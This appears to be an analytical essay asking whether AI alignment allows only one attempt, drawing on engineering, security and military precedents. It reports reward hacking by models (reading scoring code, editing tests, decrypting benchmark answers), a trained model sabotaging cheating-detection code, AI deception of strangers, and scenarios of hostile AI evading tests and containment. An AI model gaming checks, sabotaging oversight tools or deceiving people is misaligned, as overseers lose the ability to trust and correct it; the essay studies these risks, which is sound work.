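Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. Five years ago, most examples came from games and simulations. Schneier (2021), in *When AIs Start Hacking*, explained that an AI can find a new trick only where someone has specified the rules, the goal and the feedback in a form a computer can use. He thought the ambiguity of most real systems would protect them for a while. Programming had little of this protection, because a set of automatic tests is a formal goal of this kind.

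In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, reported on a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster. The model found where the scoring code had already stored the correct answer, returned that answer, and interfered with the time measurement. METR found such reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (under 1%) on a broader set of software tasks. It suspected the rates differed because the model could see the scoring code in the first set, which is the same advantage an attacker gets from reading a program's code. METR also asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

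ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from October 2025, measures cheating more directly. It takes programming exercises and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. A programmer who follows the instructions must fail these tests, so every pass is a sign of cheating. On one set of realistic exercises, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Its methods included editing the tests and writing code that recognised specific test cases. Stricter instructions reduced cheating greatly on short exercises but much less on longer ones.

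Models have also found weaknesses that nobody planted. In March 2026 Anthropic reported on a test that required Claude Opus 4.6 to find obscure facts on the web. On just 2 of 1,266 questions, the model gave up on the ordinary search, guessed that the question came from a test, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answers. The test's makers had encrypted the answers to keep them out of sight, probably without considering that a model taking the test might look for the key.

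The rates in these experiments aren't estimates of how often models cheat in ordinary use, because ImpossibleBench leaves no honest way to pass and METR's high figure comes from a small number of tasks. The experiments do show that optimisation finds flaws in graders without anyone intending it, and that it finds more of them where the grader is easier to inspect. They also count against Pope's argument that an AI doesn't need to be immune to every bad input if it steers away from situations that would corrupt its behaviour, as people avoid being tortured. That seemed a fair description of the chatbots of 2023, but o3 looked for tricks on its tasks even though it could say, when asked, that they were unwanted.

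Exploiting a grader is very different from trying to overthrow people. A model that edits a test has, at most, the goal of scoring high on that test. This behavior would support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument only if models went from exploiting graders to exploiting the people who run the graders.

Anthropic looked for this in an experiment it published in November 2025. Researchers gave a partly trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that no one had rewarded. Training for high scores had produced a model that acted rather like an adversary. When asked to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

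The same researchers found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it went on cheating, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Apparently the model had been generalising from the idea that it was the kind of system that breaks rules. The experiment shows that a flaw in a grader can lead to hostile behaviour that nobody put there, but also that developers who understand how this happens can prevent most of it, at least in a model too weak to hide the result.

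In AISI's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 deceived strangers while trying to solve an exercise. That too looks more like a strong push towards a goal than like ill will, but the difference would have mattered little to the project's maintainer if he had accepted the code.

### Living with breaches

Companies often lose data to attackers and stay in business. The essay *Security Mindset*, by someone who has worked in both attack and defence since 2000, gives the example of TJX, an American retailer. TJX suffered one of the largest data thefts in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. The essay suggests that probably no more than a few substantial programs could survive a year in which anyone who found a flaw would earn a million dollars. Society still depends on such programs because it can repair them and bear the losses in the meantime.

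Computer security has also learned mainly from repeated failure. The writer tested one organisation's website every year and each time reported the same weakness, which let outsiders insert their own code into its pages. The staff kept adding filters to block whatever he had tried last. The proper solution, which the industry recognised only after a great many attacks, was to change how the site displayed text from users so that a browser would never run it as code. He expects alignment researchers to have far fewer failures to learn from, since the first real one may kill them.

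That view describes a takeover fairly, but it is too gloomy about milder failures. Reward hacking supplies real examples every week, and Anthropic found its remedy by studying them. In computer security, a determined opponent nearly always gets in eventually, and the victims nearly always recover. With a superintelligence that wanted to get out, the opponent would still nearly always succeed, but we could no longer expect to recover.

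Security researchers can also tell more easily than alignment researchers when they have failed. Pope observes that breaking a security system gives a clear signal, whereas alignment researchers usually disagree about what a new result means. With HAWK, for example, anyone could run Anthropic's code and watch it recover a key. But when a cunning user gets bad answers from a chatbot, some people take them as proof that its training has failed, while others, including Pope, think they reveal little about its values. Researchers learn more slowly from breaches when they don't agree on what counts as one.

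### What engineers can prove

For some software, engineers can use formal verification instead of relying on testing or on surviving attacks. They write an exact statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and construct a mathematical proof that the program meets it, which a computer then checks. The proof covers every possible input, including rare ones that testing could miss and a clever attacker might find. For the program in the 64-bit example, such a proof would show that it works for all values.

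The best-known case is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its makers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do what the specification requires, after about 20 person-years of work. Such a proof rules out whole families of flaws. For example, a commenter in *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* points out that a C program proved correct can't contain a buffer overflow, because the overflow would make the proof fail.

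The title of that discussion comes from a claim, based on the halting problem in the theory of computing, that appears in the practitioner's essay. The claim goes too far, because the halting problem only shows that no single method can settle, for every program, questions such as whether it will ever stop running. People can still prove things about a particular program that they have written with proof in mind.

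Proofs depend on their assumptions. The proof for seL4 assumes that the processor works as described, and in 2018 researchers showed that many common processors leak secrets through small differences in timing. A proof can also be valid but establish the wrong thing. Cryptography Engineering warns that a machine-checked proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and that human experts often have to judge whether the statement means what people think it means.

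The main obstacle for alignment is that nobody has an exact statement of what people intend an AI to do, or even of a single part such as "never mislead the user". Engineers can make "the program never writes outside its allotted memory" exact. But a rule against false sentences would permit misleading true ones, and a rule against causing false beliefs would forbid a model from writing a detective story or explaining a subject in simplified terms. A strong optimiser that satisfied the written rule would exploit the gaps between that rule and what its makers intended, as o3 exploited METR's scoring code.

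Size also makes large models harder to verify. The developers of seL4 knew the purpose of every line of its code, but no one can yet explain most of the weights in a large model. Even with a perfect specification, engineers wouldn't know how to begin proving that such a model meets it in every situation.

Engineers can prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that decides which files it may open or whether it can reach the internet. The practitioner reports that he found ways to rule out about 80% of the flaws in web applications, usually by removing a dangerous ability altogether. For example, buffer overflows disappeared from web applications once programmers could no longer manage memory directly. He doubts that AI researchers would accept similar limits, and the companies' products support his view, because customers want agents that can browse, write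 code and send email. A proof can guarantee that an agent sends messages only to approved addresses, but not that the messages are honest.

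## What the three precedents show together

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, alignment combines the difficulties of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. That sounds harder than any of the three alone, but how much harder depends on whether the difficulties have separate causes or a shared one.

### How risks add up

Suppose a project works only if ten independent things all go right, and each has a 95% chance. The chance that all ten go right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, the team would have to raise each individual chance to about 99.5%.

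A former aerospace engineer who commented on *Irretrievability* roughly estimated the odds for the complacent probe team that Yudkowsky imagined, assuming the team was clever and well funded. The engineer gave it a 6 to 12% chance of getting its rocket's upper stage to work in space and a 2 to 4% chance of building a working lander, for a combined chance of about 0.3%.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project applies the same arithmetic to AI in another comment. He expects more than one critical attempt, because each generation of AI will help build the next and any of them could go wrong. If two attempts each had an independent one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%. He puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies keep racing, and he attributes this more to the race than to the number of attempts.

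Modest risks can add up too. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes three ways training might produce a dangerous model. The first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, might do it alone, later training might bring out a misaligned character, or training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, might reward a model for seeking power. In early 2024, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimated the chances of these being catastrophic at 5–10%, 10–15% and 20–25% respectively. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would be catastrophic was between 32 and 43%. He has since lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, which reduces the total only slightly.

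Engineers can reduce much of this accumulated risk with spares. If each of the ten requirements had an independent backup that also worked 95% of the time, each requirement would fail only 0.25% of the time, and the chance that all ten held would rise from 60% to 97.5%. Viking 1 had a spare of this kind, a second receiver, which later broke.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent a disaster, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If they always fail for the same reason, the second and third add nothing. Even if a shared cause accounts for only a fifth of each safeguard's failures, all three fail together about 2% of the time, 20 times as often as if all their failures were independent.

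| | Independent causes | A single shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All ten requirements hold (95% each) | 60% | 95% |
| All three safeguards fail (10% each) | 0.1% | 10% |

A shared cause therefore improves the odds for a project that needs everything to go right, but it makes backups less reliable. Viking 1's emergency transmission, for example, was a weak backup because it depended on the same antenna.

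Safety engineers call the use of several overlapping safeguards defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it, and ask whether alignment methods would fail independently. They checked seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods are easy to add to current training: learning from people's ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including early deception by the model and sudden jumps in capability. Using all three together would therefore give much less protection than multiplying their individual failure probabilities suggests.

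Other pairs of safeguards look less likely to fail together. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour. Dung and Mai think only one condition would clearly defeat both, which is that the model generalises from its training in a dangerous way. Their table records judgments rather than measured failure rates, and they call the analysis exploratory. Still, it is more useful for developers to ask whether their safeguards would fail under the same conditions than to ask how many they have.

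Optimists generally think of AI safety as a set of layers. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) predicts that it will resemble nuclear or air safety, in which people keep adding precautions and patching holes until the system is safe enough. Yudkowsky thinks the layers would fail together. When people suggest that several superintelligences could keep one another in check, he replies that if nobody knows how to align any of them, they can strike a deal with one another that leaves humanity out.

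The problems shown by the three precedents could all have the same cause in an AI. An AI with hostile aims might block repairs, behave well in tests and search for flaws in its containment. These correspond to the probe that nobody can reach, the misleading ground test and the computer intruder. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a superintelligence has a 20% chance of turning out hostile and that a hostile one would defeat all three precautions. There would then be a 20% chance of all three failing together. Treating them as three independent 20% risks would overstate the chance of at least one failure, at 49%, and understate the chance of all three failing, at 0.8%.

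So adding up the analogies overstates the chance of failure and understates how complete it would be. Most of the risk in this example depends on how likely training is to produce hostile aims, and none of the three engineering fields provides evidence about that.

### Steam engines and Moon rockets

Yudkowsky and Soares chose fields that are famous for being difficult. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, included easier comparisons in his scale of how hard alignment might be. The scale runs from trivial to impossible, and the steps between are, in increasing difficulty, the steam engine, the Apollo Moon landings and P versus NP (an open problem in theoretical computer science).

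Hubinger thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect. He considers current models fairly well aligned, but thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still quite possible. People can so far check what models do by reading a record of it, but if models become too sophisticated for that, developers will have to design a training process and trust it to produce an aligned model without being able to confirm that it has. He calls this "one-shotting alignment", and hopes developers can prepare for it by testing the process on models with deliberately planted faults.

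*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* expresses the scale as amounts of work. Its figures are rough and come largely from asking language models for estimates.

| Field | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

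The author concludes that alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than Apollo, and guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20% of the work. Comparing person-years is a sensible way to think about budgets, but it doesn't measure how many failures a field can survive. Boilers exploded for decades while engineers worked out how to prevent the explosions. Apollo crews landed on the Moon on six of seven attempts, and the crew that didn't land returned safely.

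The steam engine's history also includes a case that is awkward for optimists. According to a popular story, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot left brakes off the steam vehicle he built in 1769 and drove it into a wall. Steam pumps stand still and don't need brakes, so long experience with them didn't help with this new requirement.

Fire is another possible precedent. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that people deal with fire through fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes, not by making matches safe. As of 2014, the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen wants the world to have similar protection against dangerous technologies that AI may uncover. Fire safety is a good model for limiting what careless or malicious people can do with AI, but a weaker one for dealing with a hostile superintelligence, which, unlike a fire, could look for gaps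 in the protections.

Yudkowsky has another reason to think even the hard fields are too encouraging as precedents. Good engineers succeed partly because they turn down projects they don't know how to do. An aerospace engineer would refuse to design a contagious virus that stops ageing, however careful the safety procedures, because nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work. The success rate of space probes therefore reflects only projects that experts already expected to work if nothing surprising happened. He thinks a superintelligence built with present methods would not be such a project.

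This is a fair warning about using success rates from other fields. But people have made useful things without much theory. Yudkowsky himself mentions the metallurgists who produced good alloys by trial and error before anyone could predict a metal's crystal structure. They could melt down a bad batch and start again, so the argument again depends on how many tries developers will get.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

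On the companion site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ten ways in which superintelligence is a harder problem than nuclear weapons. Most are about the technology. Nuclear weapons aren't smarter than people, don't copy themselves, don't improve themselves and don't make plans. Engineers understand them well enough to calculate roughly how powerful a weapon will be before building it. Nuclear weapons are also hard to reproduce, whereas a company that has one AI could be running 100,000 copies a week later. Most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors to rebuild.

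The remaining three points are about people. No venture-funded companies are increasing the world's nuclear stockpile tenfold every year. Physicists agree that nuclear explosions kill people. The leaders of major powers regard nuclear war as a real and unacceptable danger. These circumstances could change through politics, unlike the properties of software.

Nielsen recounts that the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected 6 megatons and got 15. He is glad that physicists made their mistake about the lithium and not about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The atmosphere calculation shows that people can sometimes settle a one-shot question in advance, but Castle Bravo shows how far off a calculation can be even in a field with an excellent theory. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's point about calculation, though it supports their general pessimism.

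They also give two ways in which AI might be an easier problem than a nuclear power plant. First, AI could help align AI. They doubt this will matter much, because people have no good way to check proposed solutions, and an AI that could find a good solution would already have to be very capable and very well aligned. Second, people who really understood AI could make many choices about how it thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. They add that nobody is near that level of understanding. They conclude that analogies for superintelligence exist but "only apply in narrow ways".

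Kraus warns that historical comparisons can lead to mistaken parallels when a technology has no clear precedent, and he calls the nuclear list "simply another analogy". The best reply is that the list consists mostly of differences, and that several of its items are true regardless of the comparison with nuclear weapons. For example, the comparison draws attention to how easily software can be copied, but the evidence for that comes from software itself.

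Kraus also objects that nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, whereas AI's predecessors are mostly fairly harmless chat assistants. On Bartha's test, this matters only if whatever made the predecessors harmless will also affect their successors. Chat assistants are harmless partly because developers train them to be, which might carry over, and partly because they can't do very much, which won't. AI systems have also become less harmless since Kraus wrote in December 2025. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 deceived strangers during a test of its hacking skill.

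### The Maginot Line

A country can survive losing a space probe or having a reactor explode. In 2026 Yudkowsky added a precedent with higher stakes, France's defeat in 1940. He compares it to gambler's ruin, the mathematical term for how players who keep betting everything they have eventually lose it all and can't bet again.

France began building the Maginot Line in 1929 and gave the forts underground railways and air conditioning. French commanders left the Ardennes forest less well defended because they thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to move troops into place. The Germans organised the crossing carefully, protected it from air attack, and were through before the French could respond. France fell in six weeks, according to World History Encyclopedia.

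Yudkowsky uses the example against people who say that AI developers will get many tries because they will build many AIs. He also makes the good point that a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times but may have the money for only one attempt at becoming a business.

According to We Are The Mighty, a popular military site, some historians blame France's defeat on its diplomacy and tank tactics, not on the Maginot Line. On that view, the forts protected the places where they stood and the attackers went elsewhere, as computer intruders do. The Allies could liberate France in 1944 because Germany hadn't defeated them too, but after a takeover by a superintelligence there might be nobody left to help.

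Steve, the commenter who pointed out that Germany's one-shot plan succeeded, agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment is very hard but doesn't think the single try is the reason. An army only has to make fewer mistakes than its enemy, but a space probe has no opponent whose mistakes could make its task easier. Steve therefore attributes the difficulty to the nature of the task and to the gap between safe tests and the real event.

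Another reader added that the weaker side has a better chance in a single contest than in a series. A stronger player who wins 60% of individual games wins 68% of best-of-five matches. A misaligned AI that tries to take over may also get only one attempt, because people may shut it down if they catch it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, people catch a misaligned AI at its first attempt.

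But people would have to succeed every time. If developers replaced each AI they caught with another trained the same way, and had a 90% chance of catching each attempt, their chance of catching all of the first seven attempts would be about 48%. They would need to learn enough from each attempt to make the next one less likely.

### Which risks allow only one attempt

In a comment on *Irretrievability*, Matthew asked whether there is any extinction risk that Yudkowsky's supporters would not call one-shot. If "one-shot" means only "irreversible", it adds nothing, because extinction is always irreversible. If it means that nobody has tried before, then whether a risk is one-shot depends on what counts as a try. Deflecting a small asteroid might count as a first try at deflecting a large one, and surviving GPT-2 in 2019 might count as a first try at surviving AI.

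The most useful definition is that a critical try must itself be likely to prevent later ones. By this standard, attempts to stop an asteroid are usually not critical, because the asteroid only sets a time limit. But a shield close to the Earth would be a critical try, because nobody would find out whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. Similarly, France could not find out whether the Maginot Line worked until Germany invaded.

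Global warming is also mostly a problem with a time limit, since people can try many partial remedies and drop those that don't work. Yudkowsky thinks it still has something in common with a one-shot problem, because it is hard to reverse. Matthew's third example was a generation of genetically engineered people who turn out to be brilliant psychopaths. One reply argued that this could be a critical try if it happened on a large scale. The engineered people could pass the mistake on, since they would vote, rise to leading positions and help decide how to engineer the next generation.

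Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use almost the same example to argue the opposite. They expect both enhanced humans and AIs to pass through many intermediate stages, during which everyone else could notice problems and adjust. They compare AIs at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. Intermediate stages give people more chances to correct a mistake, but only while they still control what happens next. Which side the example supports therefore depends on how quickly people would notice the problem.

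Kokotajlo treats "first" and "critical" as separate properties of an attempt. If ten identical capsules have already carried astronauts safely to the space station, the eleventh flight is hardly a first attempt, even with a new crew. An attempt is critical if failure would be unacceptable. Developers could therefore make a dangerous attempt less of a first by testing under very realistic conditions, or less critical by adding safeguards that limit the damage, though this works only if the safeguards don't fail together.

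Under this definition, launching a superintelligence is a critical try only if a failure could leave the AI both willing and able to stop people from trying again. If a superintelligence were useless but obedient, its makers could replace it. Yudkowsky accepts that some errors would be survivable but claims that a severe enough one would not be.

Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who disputes that people can learn little from weaker AIs, avoids the word "one-shot". He says that each level of capability carries some chance of a catastrophe that nobody can undo, and that preparation at earlier levels can lower it. If the chances at successive levels are r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance of getting through n levels is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ). Ten levels at 5% each give the same 60% as the ten requirements. If the risk started at 5% and preparation halved it at each later level, the chance of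 getting through all ten would be about 90%. Both sides could accept this formula, and the debate would improve if they argued about the numbers.

### Analogies in place of evidence

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make the more basic objection that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and analogies where it should give evidence. In the chapter on why AIs would end up with the wrong goals, the critics counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but effectively no experiments. They also call the theory unfalsifiable, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour by current models as very weak evidence of friendly aims. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

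Some people think the relevant precedents are cars, planes and electricity, which became safer as people used them and fixed what went wrong. They think the same has happened with language models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found and patched problems. That record is evidence about faults that developers can see and survive, but neither it nor the history of cars and planes can show that the method would work on a fault that prevented further patches.

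One reader replied that structural arguments count as evidence, as experiments do. Someone who can describe how a capable AI might deceive its trainers has a reason to worry about future AIs, even if no present model could do it. This is right, but showing that something could happen doesn't show that it's likely. The cookie example is unfair for a different reason. We trust colleagues because we know a lot about people, including what they usually want, and nobody has that background knowledge about superintelligences.

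The charge of unfalsifiability is harder to answer. On the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery by AI models as signs of "alien drives". If good behaviour by weak models proves little because a patient schemer would behave well, then bad behaviour isn't evidence of a patient schemer, though it can still be evidence that training produces drives nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues object that these vices are familiar human ones. That is less comforting than they suggest because, as another reader observed, a selfish superintelligent human would also be dangerous.

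Researchers can at least test the claim about unintended drives. Anthropic's experiment with a model that learned to cheat on programming tests is much better evidence about AI than any comparison with a reactor. It gives some support to both sides, because the model went on to misbehave in other ways, but this was largely preventable.

Transformer's *Book Review* makes a related criticism, that the book needed far more of the growing experimental evidence about AI and fewer digressions such as the five pages on reactors. A reader answered that nobody can cover everything in 233 pages, and that the book's website has much more recent research. Experiments on particular models also go out of date faster than the physics of reactors. Still, people who read only the book will learn in some detail how a reactor can run away, but much less about whether AI has the same problem.
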